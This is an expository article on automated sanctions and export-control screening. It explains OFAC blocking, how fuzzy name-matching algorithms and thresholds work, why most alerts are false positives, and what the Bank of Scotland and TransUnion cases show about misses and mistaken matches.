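# Automated Sanctions and Export-Control Screening as a Test Case for Delegating Coercion to Machines

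## What sanctions and export controls order, and who carries the orders out

Economic sanctions are legal restrictions that a government or an international body places on dealings with a country, organization or person, usually to change the target's conduct. Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technology abroad, and some depend on who will receive the item. Governments write both sets of rules, but banks, exporters, insurers and shipping companies carry them out, mostly with screening software that compares the names and addresses in accounts, payments and shipping papers with official lists. Software has helped decide whose money is blocked for years, so screening is an existing example of what happens when a state leaves coercive work partly to machines.

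The United Nations Security Council, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom issue the main sanctions lists. UN member states must put the Security Council's sanctions into effect under their own law, and the other three also list people on their own authority. The lists overlap. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) draws on 293 sources from 45 jurisdictions, including sanctions lists and company registries, and describes how the same person may appear on several lists under different spellings and aliases.

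The central agency in the United States is the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which keeps the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN List. Shalal (2026), in *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list*, put the Treasury's sanctions lists at more than 17,000 entries in July 2026. New listings rose from 880 in 2017 to over 3,000 in 2024, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*.

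Sanctions depend more heavily on names than they once did. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the agency dates from December 1950, when President Truman froze all Chinese and North Korean assets under American jurisdiction after China entered the Korean War. To apply such a freeze, a bank had to know which country an owner belonged to. Many of today's programs target particular terrorists, drug traffickers, officials, companies and ships. To apply those, a bank has to know whether its customer is one particular person, which is harder to find out.

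### Freezes, rejections and licenses

An asset freeze, which OFAC calls blocking, bars every transfer of a listed person's property. OFAC explains in its FAQs that, unlike seizure, blocking leaves title with the listed person, but the person cannot withdraw, sell or otherwise use the property without the agency's permission. The property can be bank balances, securities, goods, ships, land or contracts. Every "US person" must block it. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone inside the country, and American companies, including their foreign branches.

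Rejecting a transaction means refusing it without freezing the property involved. If a customer asks a bank to pay for goods from an embargoed territory, and no blocked person has an interest in the deal, the bank must decline the transfer but does not hold the money. Similarly, a carrier must keep a package if it finds that a blocked person has an interest in it, but may return one that the sender merely addressed to an embargoed destination without permission.

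A license permits transactions that the rules would otherwise prohibit. A general license covers anyone who meets its published conditions, for instance in humanitarian work, without an application. OFAC grants specific licenses in writing, case by case, and each allows only the persons it names to carry out a particular transaction or series of transactions.

Export controls also work through licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Entity List of foreign parties. It is unlawful to send controlled goods to anyone on the list without a license from the bureau, but a listing does not freeze money. Exporters therefore have to find out who the buyer and the final user are before they ship, which is often difficult when goods pass through intermediaries.

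Some sanctions targets appear on no list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked if listed parties together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed man owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, any US bank that holds the firm's money must freeze it, even if OFAC has never published the firm's name. Searching the SDN List for that name will not reveal this, so the bank needs to know who owns the firm.

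### One payment, from designation to report

Suppose an American importer owes $40,000 to a foreign dealer whom OFAC has just designated. A designation begins with a finding that a person meets the criteria in an executive order or a statute. A February 27 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's daily journal, records one such finding under an order against people who commit or support terrorism. After making the finding, OFAC adds the dealer to the SDN List with any identifying details it has, such as aliases, a date of birth or a passport number. It posts the list in several data formats and emails subscribers about the change.

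The importer's bank loads the new entry into its screening software. Banks generally have little choice but to automate this work because they handle so many transactions (Allen and Hatfield, 2025, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*). When the importer sends the money, the software compares the dealer's name and address with the list, usually by approximate matching that tolerates differences in spelling. Here the match is close enough that the software raises an alert.

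An analyst then has to find out whether the alert is correct. In guidance rewritten in September 2026, OFAC tells firms to compare all the details in the list entry with what they know about the party, and to ask for documents such as a driver's license or a company registration if they know too little. A match on the surname alone is weak evidence, and so is a match on the address alone, since many companies may register at one building. A firm that can reasonably conclude the match is invalid may let the payment go through.

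Here the name, birth date and country all match. The bank checks whether a license or an exemption covers the payment, finds none, and moves the $40,000 into an interest-bearing account that it may debit only as OFAC authorizes. It must report the block to OFAC within 10 business days, a deadline that also applies to rejected payments. If the bank still holds the money on June 30, it must include the money in an annual report. It must keep its records for ten years after the money is unblocked.

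No official handled this payment on its way to the blocked account, and OFAC learns of it afterward from the bank's report. That is the ordinary sequence for private payments, but there are exceptions. In a rule published in the Federal Register in May 2024, OFAC described instructions it can issue that give banks search criteria and require them to notify the agency before they process a matching transaction. The government also screens some of its own payments, using SDN data that the US Treasury supplies to federal agencies through a service named Do Not Pay.

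In the 2024 rule, OFAC estimated the paperwork at 136,784 responses a year, based on filings from April 2022 to April 2023, when sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had brought in a large number of extra reports. A newer filing with the White House budget office, OFAC's *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*, breaks down a similar total. OFAC expects 57,855 reports a year of blocked financial property, 914 of other blocked property and 60,128 of rejected transactions. Almost three-quarters of these arrive in bulk submissions, which OFAC describes as largely automated. The filing counts about 10,900 respondents across every kind of response it covers. Most send a handful of responses, while the busiest may send 17,800.

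OFAC's totals don't show how many customers and payments the software flagged, because a firm that clears an alert has nothing to report. They also don't distinguish correct blocks from mistaken ones.

### Why a block counts as coercion

In delegated coercion, the state orders that someone lose the use of money, goods or services, and private firms and their software carry out the order under threat of penalty.

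When a bank blocks a payment, it may not return the money even if it wants to, and the owner cannot take the money to a competitor. The bank is therefore doing more than choosing its business, as any company may, though that description partly fits a rejected payment, which leaves the customer with the money. The state can punish a bank that does not comply, and OFAC can in many cases impose a civil penalty on a firm that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was breaking the rules. The US Treasury describes the ultimate goal of sanctions as "a positive change in behavior" rather than punishment. That is close to a textbook description of coercion, in which someone applies pressure until the target acts differently.

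The freeze also takes effect before any hearing. A listed person can petition OFAC for removal with evidence that the listing lacks a sufficient basis or that circumstances have changed, but OFAC may decline to meet the petitioner before it completes its review. The practical defense of freezing first is that an owner with advance notice would move the money, though this assumes that the bank has found the right owner.

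Sometimes a block reaches someone the state never named. Companies under the 50 percent rule are also unnamed, but the law means to reach them. A customer blocked for sharing a listed person's name loses the use of the money just as the listed person would. The stated purpose of sanctions does not apply to that customer, because there is no conduct to change.

### Three decisions behind a stopped payment

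Complaints about sanctions often conflate three decisions that different people make on different evidence. Governments decide whom to list by weighing intelligence and foreign policy. If a listing is unjust, the state is at fault, and a matching program that made no errors would only enforce the injustice more reliably.

The firm has to determine whether a particular customer is the listed person. Smith and colleagues give an example from Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, where two entries carry the name Khalid Mehmood. The two men have different fathers, different national identity numbers, and addresses in different cities, Lahore and Attock. A rule-based matching program gave the two records a match score of 0.98, near the maximum. A bank with a customer of that name would need his identity number, or equally good evidence, to tell whether he was one of these two men or someone else.

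Older SDN entries sometimes lack a birth date, a nationality or an identification number, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. In that round, in July 2026, OFAC improved the identifying information in 22 entries and resolved 18 sets of duplicates. OFAC also publishes no "safe list" and gives innocent people who share a listed name no proof that they are not on its lists.

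A firm that is unsure about a match can hold the payment and ask for documents, let it through and risk a violation, or block it and risk freezing a stranger's money. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) recommended that firms discuss a case with the agency before blocking, unless they had an exact match or other information that the party was a target. The guidance of September 2026 leaves more of the decision to firms. OFAC still offers a hotline, but it "does not confirm potential matches or false positives" and encourages firms to make their own risk-based determinations. Doubtful cases therefore stay with the firm, which faces a penalty for only one kind of mistake, letting a prohibited payment through.

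Screening software does most of the identity checking, since it selects the few customers and payments that an analyst will review. It also affects how banks handle doubtful cases. If a bank's system holds a payment as soon as an alert appears, the payment is delayed by default, before anyone has considered the evidence. The number of people who wait then depends on the threshold, which is the lowest similarity score that triggers an alert.

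### Terms for the errors

A false positive is an alert, hold or block that falls on someone who is not the listed party. A miss, or false negative, is a listed party whom nobody stops. According to Allen and Hatfield, misses can bring penalties on the firm and make it easier for sanctioned parties to move money, while false positives slow payments, add to compliance staff's work and harm customers' experience.

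Two measures of false positives are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent customers or payments that the software flags, while the false alert share is the share of all alerts that are wrong. Because listed parties are rare, the second can be much higher than the first. For example, a bank might screen 1,000,000 payments, of which 10 involve a listed party, and its software might flag 9 of those 10 along with 5,000 innocent payments. The false positive rate is then 5,000 out of 999,990, or 0.5%, and the false alert share is 5,000 out of 5,009, or 99.8%. Neither figure counts the listed party's payment that the software missed. A vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.5% to a bank whose analysts would find almost every alert wrong.

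## How software matches a name to a sanctions list

Screening compares two pieces of text. The Wolfsberg Group's *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, written by an association of large international banks, describes it roughly this way. Banks compare a customer's name with the lists when they open an account, and again at intervals as the lists and their own records change. They also check the names in payment messages against the lists, and for cross-border payments they commonly do this before the money moves.

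The comparison has to allow for differences, because few people have only one correct name. *More than a Technical Problem* (2025), published by OpenSanctions, the organization behind an open database of sanctions targets, describes how its staff first tried to choose one official form of each name but gave up. Pablo Picasso's full name, for example, has twenty words, and no one form of it is the obvious choice.

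A typical program cleans up the text, picks out list entries for a closer look, scores how similar the names are, and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. At some point the program or an analyst also compares birth dates, ID numbers and addresses.

### Cleaning the text

Cleaning removes differences that have nothing to do with identity. Allen and Hatfield converted all text to lowercase, deleted punctuation, split names into words and expanded common abbreviations, so that "ltd" became "limited" and "intl" became "international." They wrote 17 such replacements for organization names and 37 for street addresses.

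In one example from their test data, "N.P.C. Int'l" is a variant of the listed name "NPC International," while "NVC International" is a different company. Before cleaning, a standard measure based on edit distance, explained below, gives the variant a similarity of only 0.29 to the listed name and the different company 0.94. After cleaning, the variant scores 1.00 and the different company still scores 0.94. Without cleaning, any threshold low enough to flag the variant would also flag the different company.

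Cleaning can also introduce errors. "St" usually means "street" in an address, but in "St. Mary's Lane" it means "saint." Company names can be hard to compare because the legal form can take up much of the text. OpenSanctions gives the example of a Russian firm that appears on the US list as "LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY PROMLOGISTIKA," with the Russian legal form translated. The legal form makes up 25 of the entry's 39 characters, counting spaces, so a program that does not ignore it will rate the firm as similar to many unrelated limited liability companies.

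### Choosing candidates

A bank with a million customers and a list of 17,000 entries would have 17 billion pairs to compare. To avoid comparing them all, the program uses an index to retrieve a small number of candidates for each name. The index that Smith and colleagues describe holds short runs of letters from names, along with passport numbers, tax numbers and phone numbers. Two records become a candidate pair if they share some of these. For instance, "Mellat" and "Mellot" share the three-letter runs "mel" and "ell."

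The index search has to be broad because an entry it doesn't retrieve is never scored. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the documentation for its matching software, says that the first stage is meant to make a broad selection, which the second stage evaluates more closely.

Candidate selection also changes the second stage's task. It removes most records of people and companies other than the listed party, and the unrelated records that remain tend to share a common name, a nationality or a sanctions program with that party. In Smith and colleagues' data, records of the same person or company agreed on 4.71 fields on average, while records of different ones that had passed the first stage agreed on 3.73.

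### Scoring the names

Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The International Trade Administration, a US agency that offers approximate search of a combined list of restricted parties, uses the word "star" as an example. Substituting one letter gives "stir," inserting one gives "stars" and deleting one gives "tar," so each is at distance 1 from "star."

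A distance of 1 means more in a short name than in a long one. Programs therefore usually divide the distance *d* by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1:

Levenshtein similarity = 1 − *d* / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the two strings. Allen and Hatfield's test data pair a listed name, Mellat Insurance Company, with an invented firm, Mellot Insurance Corp. "Mellat" and "Mellot" are each six letters long and differ in one letter, so their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

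Jaro similarity counts matching characters instead of edits. Two characters match if they are the same and stand in roughly the same place, which for six-letter words means no more than two positions apart. If *m* is the number of matches and *t* is half the number of matched characters that are out of order, then:

Jaro = (*m*/|*a*| + *m*/|*b*| + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3

"Mellat" and "Mellot" have five matching letters, all in the same order. Their Jaro similarity is (5/6 + 5/6 + 5/5) / 3, or 0.89.

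Jaro-Winkler similarity adds a bonus for a shared beginning. If *p* is the number of identical letters at the start, up to a maximum of four, then:

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × *p* × (1 − Jaro)

Both names begin with "Mell," so *p* is 4 and the score rises to 0.93. In lecture slides, Osterrieder (2026) works through a similar case in which the bonus raises a score from 0.952 to 0.971. Osterrieder notes that a difference near the end of a name lowers the score less than one near the beginning.

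| Measure | "Mellat" and "Mellot" | Alert at a threshold of 0.90? |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein similarity | 0.83 | No |
| Jaro | 0.89 | No |
| Jaro-Winkler | 0.93 | Yes |

Two banks could therefore screen the same name against the same list at the same threshold, and only one would get an alert. Generic words that two names share also raise the score. "Mellat Insurance Company" and "Mellot Insurance Company" agree in 23 of 24 characters, which gives a Levenshtein similarity of 0.96. That is enough for an alert, although most of the matching characters are in "Insurance Company", which only describes the type of business.

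These measures work poorly when words are missing or in a different order. Token sort, another method that Allen and Hatfield tested, puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, so that "Picasso Pablo" and "Pablo Picasso" become identical. Token-set similarity collects the words that both names contain, then builds one string from those words alone and two more that each add the remaining words from one of the names. The score is the highest similarity between any two of the three strings.

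Under token-set similarity, "Pablo Picasso" and "Pablo Ruiz Picasso" score 1.00, compared with 0.72 under plain Levenshtein similarity. The higher score is useful when a passport leaves out a middle name, but "Pablo" alone also scores 1.00 against "Pablo Ruiz Picasso," so a single common word can look like a perfect match.

Phonetic methods compare how names sound. Soundex, an old and simple one, keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. "Mellat" and "Mellot" both become M430, so they match exactly.

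### What OFAC's own search tool uses

OFAC runs a free public web page for searching its lists. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, in a version archived in 2020, explains that the page makes two comparisons. The first applies Jaro-Winkler to the whole name. The second splits the name into parts, compares each part using both Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and combines the results. The user sees the higher of the two scores, so a listed name can appear in the results even if it scores low on one comparison.

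OFAC added another algorithm to Sanctions List Search in January 2021, according to its *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021). Allen and Hatfield list the tool's methods as edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic algorithm. OFAC warned that the upgrade could change search results and advised users who had tested the old version to test the new one too.

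OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that approximate matching applies only to the name field. ID numbers must match character for character, and the archived guidance advised searching for them both with and without punctuation.

OFAC intends its search page for individual users and tells firms not to run automated searches through it. A bank's own software may therefore score a name differently than OFAC's page does. In June 2026, OpenSanctions added an algorithm that imitates OFAC's tool. Its developers reverse-engineered the tool from OFAC's explanations and its live behavior. OFAC uses the Jaro-Winkler method itself, but its regulations do not explicitly require any particular way of screening, so Osterrieder's slides overstate the agency's position when they call Jaro-Winkler the "OFAC-recommended baseline."

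### Where to set the threshold

The slider on OFAC's search page starts at 100, which OFAC defines as an exact match, and users can lower it to see more results. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a setting, saying that the facts of each search differ. Users have to choose one based on their own assessment of risk.

Software suppliers offer default thresholds. OpenSanctions sets its default at 0.70 and suggests 0.80 or 0.85 for firms with little tolerance for false positives. Allen and Hatfield treated values from 80 to 95, on a 100-point scale, as realistic. These numbers mean little without the formula that produces the scores. OpenSanctions says that one of its older models produces much lower scores than the model before it, and suggests a threshold of 0.5 for that model alone. An examiner who knows only that a bank uses 0.85 can't tell whether its screening is strict.

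With any formula, raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more misses. For example, if a payment names "Mellot," the bank's program might calculate a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.93 against "Mellat." The score is the same whether the sender misspelled the listed company's name or is paying an unrelated firm that really is called Mellot. At a threshold of 0.90, the bank gets an alert in both cases, and at 0.95 it gets none. The higher threshold avoids delaying the payment to the unrelated firm, but it also lets through the payment meant for the listed company.

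A threshold could avoid this trade-off only if every variant of a listed name scored higher than every unrelated name. Simple string formulas fall far short of this. When Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold for the four formulas they tested, precision, the share of flagged pairs that were true matches, rose. But they write that recall, the share of true matches that the program flagged, "plummets."

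Smith and colleagues tested a matcher with the opposite setting, a threshold of 0.15, in keeping with OpenSanctions' preference for catching every possible match and leaving analysts to reject the false ones. The program found 99.4% of the true matches, but it also accepted about 62% of the pairs that were not matches. Those pairs were unusually hard because candidate selection had already removed the easy ones, so the 62% figure does not apply to a bank's ordinary customers.

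A low threshold can cause misses too, if it produces more alerts than people can review. In 2023, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, tested 45 screening systems at 22 financial institutions. It judged most of the institutions' software effective overall but found deficiencies at every institution. Its *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024) gives an example of poor practice in which an institution loosened its matching to catch altered names without working out how many extra alerts would follow. The staff could not keep up and closed alerts as false positives without investigating them properly.

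Under the guidelines, institutions should test their software to find a setting that misses few or no listed parties while avoiding an "extensive number of false positives." Some institutions also keep a list of harmless customers who often trigger alerts, so that the program can suppress those alerts. Latvijas Banka warns that institutions need to screen this list regularly too. Otherwise, the program may keep suppressing alerts for a customer after a government adds that customer to its sanctions list.

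### Comparing birth dates, ID numbers and addresses

A bank can keep a low threshold for spelling and still rule out a customer whose birth date and passport number differ from those in the list entry. OpenSanctions' current default matcher, in place since December 2025, lowers the score when countries, birth dates, genders or addresses differ. If the software compares only names, an analyst has to check the other details after the alert.

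A matching passport number is close to conclusive evidence that two records refer to the same person, but many records do not contain one. Birth dates are less reliable because clerks mistype them. Latvijas Banka's catalogue of common matching techniques includes adjustments for a swapped day and month and for the wrong decade. The country listed in a record can also mislead. Smith and colleagues counted 12,453 pairs of records that referred to the same person or organization but listed entirely different countries. A program that ruled out a match whenever the countries differed would have missed all of these pairs.

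Giving these details too little weight produces the opposite mistake. The program that scored Pakistan's two Khalid Mehmoods at 0.98, despite their different ID numbers and fathers, was a logistic regression. This statistical formula combined 18 signals into one number. Some of the signals concerned dates and identifiers, but the two records agreed on name, country and sanctions program.

Raising the threshold would hardly have helped, because a setting above 0.98 would reject most true matches in which the spelling differs at all. According to OpenSanctions' documentation, this model produces high scores only when several attributes match, such as a name together with a birth date or an ID number. But for the two Mehmoods, a shared name and a few broad similarities were enough for a high score. OpenSanctions now lists the model as deprecated.

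Both men are on the list, so confusing them would corrupt a database but would not freeze an unlisted person's money. The danger is to a third Khalid Mehmood who is not on any list. If the bank has only his name and country, he matches both entries about as closely as they match each other.

### Transliteration and sparse entries

Transliteration means writing a name from one script in the letters of another. As OpenSanctions explains, Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowels unwritten, so whoever writes the name in Latin letters has to supply them. The Arabic name that Pakistani records spell "Mehmood" also appears as "Mahmud" and "Mahmoud." Although "Mehmood" and "Mahmud" are the same name, their Levenshtein similarity is only 0.57, compared with 0.83 for "Mellat" and "Mellot." Soundex handles this case better because it gives both spellings the same code, M530.

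Transliteration can make screening software miss a sanctioned person whose name has several Latin spellings. It can also produce false positives, because different names may be spelled the same way. Many Chinese characters share a Latin spelling, for example, so people whose names are different in Chinese may have identical names in a bank's records.

Matching names across scripts is harder still. OpenSanctions acknowledges that its software makes more errors when it compares names in different writing systems, and its phonetic methods do not work for scripts without an alphabet. In Smith and colleagues' data, 3.83% of pairs combined a name in Latin letters with one in another script. They estimate that a system that ignored transliteration would miss about one labeled pair in 25.

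Allen and Hatfield left individuals' names out of their test because so many on OFAC's lists are phonetic transliterations. The ten countries they tested mostly use the Roman alphabet. They caution that cleaning is less reliable for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists. Cleaning therefore probably helps real screening less than it helped in their test.

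Sparse list entries, like the older ones that the US Treasury has begun to update or remove, make these problems worse. If an entry consists of little more than a name, anyone with that name matches it as well as the listed person does, and the bank has nothing to rule them out with. A bank that raises its threshold to reduce these alerts will miss more variant spellings of every other name on the list.

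The typical record in Smith and colleagues' data has five fields filled in, and only 13.8% of records include an alias. A firm may have just as little information about the party it is screening. OpenSanctions notes that it may have only a name and perhaps a country of residence. According to the Wolfsberg Group, a bank that lacks enough information to tell a true match from a false one may need other controls or a change in how it does business.

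Governments can reduce misses by adding aliases to an entry. Each alias, however, is also another string that an unrelated person's name might resemble.

### Weak aliases

OFAC marks some aliases as weak, meaning that they are broad or generic names that would set off many false alerts in an automated system. OFAC's examples include nicknames, noms de guerre and unusually common acronyms. It keeps them in its entries because people do use them for the listed party, so they can help confirm a match that other information has already suggested.

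Before issuing its guidance in January 2011, OFAC ran every alias on the SDN List through a program that looked for features likely to produce false positives. According to OFAC's *Weak Aliases*, these were short names, digits, words typical of nicknames ("Ahmed the Tall"), references to places ("Ahmed the Sudanese") and two-word names that began with a very common prefix ("Mr. Smith"). OFAC's specialists then reviewed each flagged alias and made the final decision on whether it was weak. Weak aliases appear in double quotation marks in the text version of the list, and some data files have a separate field for them.

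OFAC does not generally expect firms to screen for weak aliases. It says it will not normally penalize a firm for processing a prohibited transaction if a weak alias was the only sign of the listed party, the people involved had no other reason to know, and the firm maintains a rigorous compliance program. OFAC has in effect accepted some missed matches on weak aliases in exchange for fewer false positives, and has told firms so in advance. It offers no such assurance to a firm that chose a reasonable match threshold and missed a listed party.

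Latvijas Banka noted in 2024 that the EU and the UN had not clearly stated whether firms must screen for weak aliases. It considered leaving them out good practice for institutions that had assessed the risk and documented their reasons.

The Latvian guidelines also describe an institution that bought its list from a vendor. The vendor classified aliases by its own rules and could mark a name as weak even if the official list treated it as strong. The institution didn't know this, so it was not screening for some names that the government considered good identifiers. A private vendor had therefore narrowed the government list that the institution was legally responsible for applying.

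### The Bank of Scotland case

On February 6, 2023, a person whom the UK had sanctioned in December 2020 opened a current account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. The customer, a British citizen, used a UK passport that spelled the name differently from the UK sanctions list, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). On the passport, the forename had one changed letter and one extra letter, the surname had one changed letter, and the middle name was missing. The changed letters were common equivalents in transliteration from Russian.

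The bank's sanctions software raised no alert. Over the next 18 days, the bank processed 24 payments to and from the account, worth £77,383.39. Four payments into the account made up £76,000 of that.

OFSI attributed the miss to two weaknesses. The software did not recognize the two spellings as equivalent, and neither the bank nor an outside supplier had added enough variant spellings to the list. OFSI thought fixing either weakness might have prevented the miss.

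The bank's parent, Lloyds Banking Group, already had the passport spelling in a commercial list it had bought to check for politically exposed persons. Banks check for these people, who have prominent public roles or are close to someone who does, because they may present a higher risk of corruption. The check raised an alert on February 7, one day after the account opened. Lloyds had not bought a commercial list for its sanctions screening.

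An employee began reviewing the alert on February 20 and found through a manual search of news and other public sources that the customer had been sanctioned. The employee then concluded that both the UK and the EU had since removed the customer from their lists, but only the EU had. The review procedures did not explicitly require staff to pass every possible sanctions connection to a specialist team, and the account stayed open. The bank restricted it on February 24, after an internal investigation of a related account identified the customer. Between the review and the restriction, £75,000 reached the account.

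Lloyds reported the breach voluntarily, which halved the penalty from £320,000 to £160,000. OFSI imposed it in November 2025 and published the details in January 2026. OFSI's later post about the case, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), advised firms to ask whether their screening can cope with variant spellings and transliterations. British rules do not require banks to buy commercial lists, but OFSI treated the lack of one as an aggravating factor. It expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions to improve on the official list in some way.

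## How many alerts are wrong and whom they stop

In the earlier example, a bank screened 1,000,000 payments, 10 of which involved a listed party. The software flagged only 0.5% of the innocent payments, but 99.8% of its alerts were wrong.

The share is this high because innocent payments vastly outnumber the others. If *b* is the share of payments that involve a listed party, *r* is the share of those payments that the software catches, and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

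False alert share = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *rb*)

Better detection barely changes the share of alerts that are wrong. Raising *r* from 90% to 95% gives an average of 9.5 correct alerts alongside the 5,000 false ones, so 99.8% of alerts are still wrong. The share is the same if the software catches all 10 listed parties. Reducing false positives lowers it more, but slowly. In Allen and Hatfield's test, language models cut false positives by 92%. With a cut of that size, the software would flag about 4,600 fewer innocent payments, but it would still raise about 400 false alerts and 9.5 correct ones, so about 98% of alerts would be wrong. For half the alerts to be correct, it could flag only one innocent payment in about 105,000.

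The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many payments involve listed parties. If 1,000 of the million payments did, perhaps because the bank handles a lot of trade with a heavily sanctioned country, the same software would raise 950 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so 84% would be wrong. A bank with a lower share of false alerts may therefore have riskier customers rather than better software.

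These figures are counts of alerts, not people. A matching program gives the same name the same score every time, so a customer whose name scores above the threshold can trigger an alert with every payment until someone sets the program to ignore the match. Over a year, 5,000 false alerts could mean 5,000 customers flagged once each, or about 417 customers flagged every month.

### Where the 90 to 95% figure comes from

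Articles about compliance often state that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. In *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of the software vendor DataVisor, Furst credits the figure to a report by the consulting firm PwC. But Furst was writing about transaction monitoring, which looks for payment patterns that suggest money laundering. That is a different task from comparing names with a sanctions list.

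The same range later appeared in discussions of sanctions. Engineering News' *How can automation and AI bolster the fight against money laundering* (2020) said that "at least 90 to 95 percent" of the alerts banks process were false positives, and that this was especially true of watchlist screening.

A paper on the website of Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, estimates that about 70 to 95% of transaction-monitoring alerts are false positives, but warns that the data are difficult to collate. It also reports that only 2 to 10% of alerts lead to a report to the authorities. If 70% of alerts are false and at most 10% lead to a report, at least 20% fall into neither group, so the paper's sources probably differ in how they define a false positive. For customer screening, The Global Treasurer's *False positives* (2015) gave a range of 75 to 85% at a typical bank.

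The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), prepared for a law on instant payments, gives the highest figure, with false positives making up "as much as 99.8%" of the payments that sanctions software flags. The Commission took this number from payment firms' answers to a consultation and other industry feedback, not from an audit. The firms had an interest in the outcome, since the Commission estimated that its preferred change to the screening rules would save them billions of euros a year. The law's recitals, quoted in JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*, refer only to a "large majority" of flagged payments.

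The 90 to 95% figure therefore comes from a consulting firm, vendors and the trade press, not from a regulator, a central bank or a bank's audited count. People who work with these systems do agree that the large majority of alerts are false. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026), written at a Turkish bank, describes alerts as "almost all false positives" but gives no percentage. The arithmetic also suggests that the share of false positives in payment screening could well be above 95%, but the public evidence is too weak to support a precise number.

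### Brief holds and rejected payments

Many false alerts do customers little harm. In 2019, ACAMS Today, a trade magazine for financial crime specialists, described an unnamed top-10 US bank whose system flagged one wire transfer in three. Reviewers cleared 97% of the flagged transfers, most of them in less than two minutes. The bank wrongly flagged at least 32% of its wires, more than 60 times the rate in the example above. The other 3% of alerts amounted to 1% of all its wires, far too many for all of them to have involved sanctioned parties. Reviewers presumably cleared most of those as well, after a longer delay.

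In the EU, an instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time to review an alert. The European Commission found that payment firms therefore rejected flagged payments immediately, even if the alert later turned out to be false. Some of these payments could still go through as ordinary transfers, which usually arrive by the next business day.

Eleven firms told the European Commission that screening had led them to reject between 0.4% and 9.4% of their cross-border instant payments over the previous 12 months, with an average of 3.5%. The Commission's *Instant Payments* (2022), the one-page factsheet that accompanied the proposal, gave only the highest figure, 9.4%. For ordinary transfers, the rejection rate was close to zero because staff had time to check the alerts.

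The Commission estimated that people and businesses made about 15 million cross-border instant payments in euros in 2020. If the eleven firms were typical, their average rejection rate of 3.5% would mean about 525,000 rejected payments a year, nearly all of them legitimate. But eleven firms are a small sample, and the wide range of their rates suggests that their software settings differed greatly.

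Part of the problem was that the payer's firm and the recipient's firm each checked both names, so every payment had two chances to trigger a false alert. If each firm had independently flagged 0.5% of innocent payments, together they would have stopped about 1%.

Since January 2025, EU law has required payment firms in the euro area to check their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, rather than during each instant payment. This lets staff investigate an alert without holding up a payment. Even so, in an industry survey reported by FF News, 54% of banks described a surge in payments rejected over sanctions screening under the euro instant payment scheme. One possible reason is that the law does not cover other sanctions lists, such as those of individual countries, which banks may still check payment by payment.

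A rejected instant payment is inconvenient and can be expensive if a bill is due, but the customer still has the money and can send it another way.

### Shared names and the TransUnion cases

In 2002, TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, began selling lenders a product called OFAC Advisor. The product placed an alert on a consumer's credit report if their name resembled one on the SDN List. The federal appeals court opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (9th Cir. 2020) describes in detail how the product went wrong.

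Accuity supplied the software, which compared only first and last names. It accepted similar spellings, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes." When TransUnion added tax liens or bankruptcy judgments to a credit report, it also checked at least one other identifier, such as an address or a date of birth. OFAC alerts were the only information it matched by name alone.

Sandra Cortez sued TransUnion in 2005, after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. The company had repeatedly told her that her report had no alert. A jury awarded her $50,000 for the harm and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $100,000. In August 2010, another federal appeals court upheld the judgment in *Cortez v. Trans Union*, writing that the company could have compared her birth date with the one on the SDN List.

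Two months later, OFAC warned TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks to avoid false positive reporting" could harm innocent consumers. TransUnion began calling its alerts "potential" matches and required first and last names to match exactly. These changes reduced the false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%, which is still 500,000 people for every 100 million consumers. TransUnion could not confirm that any OFAC alert it had sold was correct.

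A person with a common first and last name could still easily match a listed name exactly. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The salesman ran a credit check, told Ramirez that he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. His wife bought it in her own name.

The credit report contained enough information to rule out a match. It named two listed men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. It also showed that the customer's middle initial was L and that he was born in 1976. The software had not compared the dates, and the salesman declined to check further.

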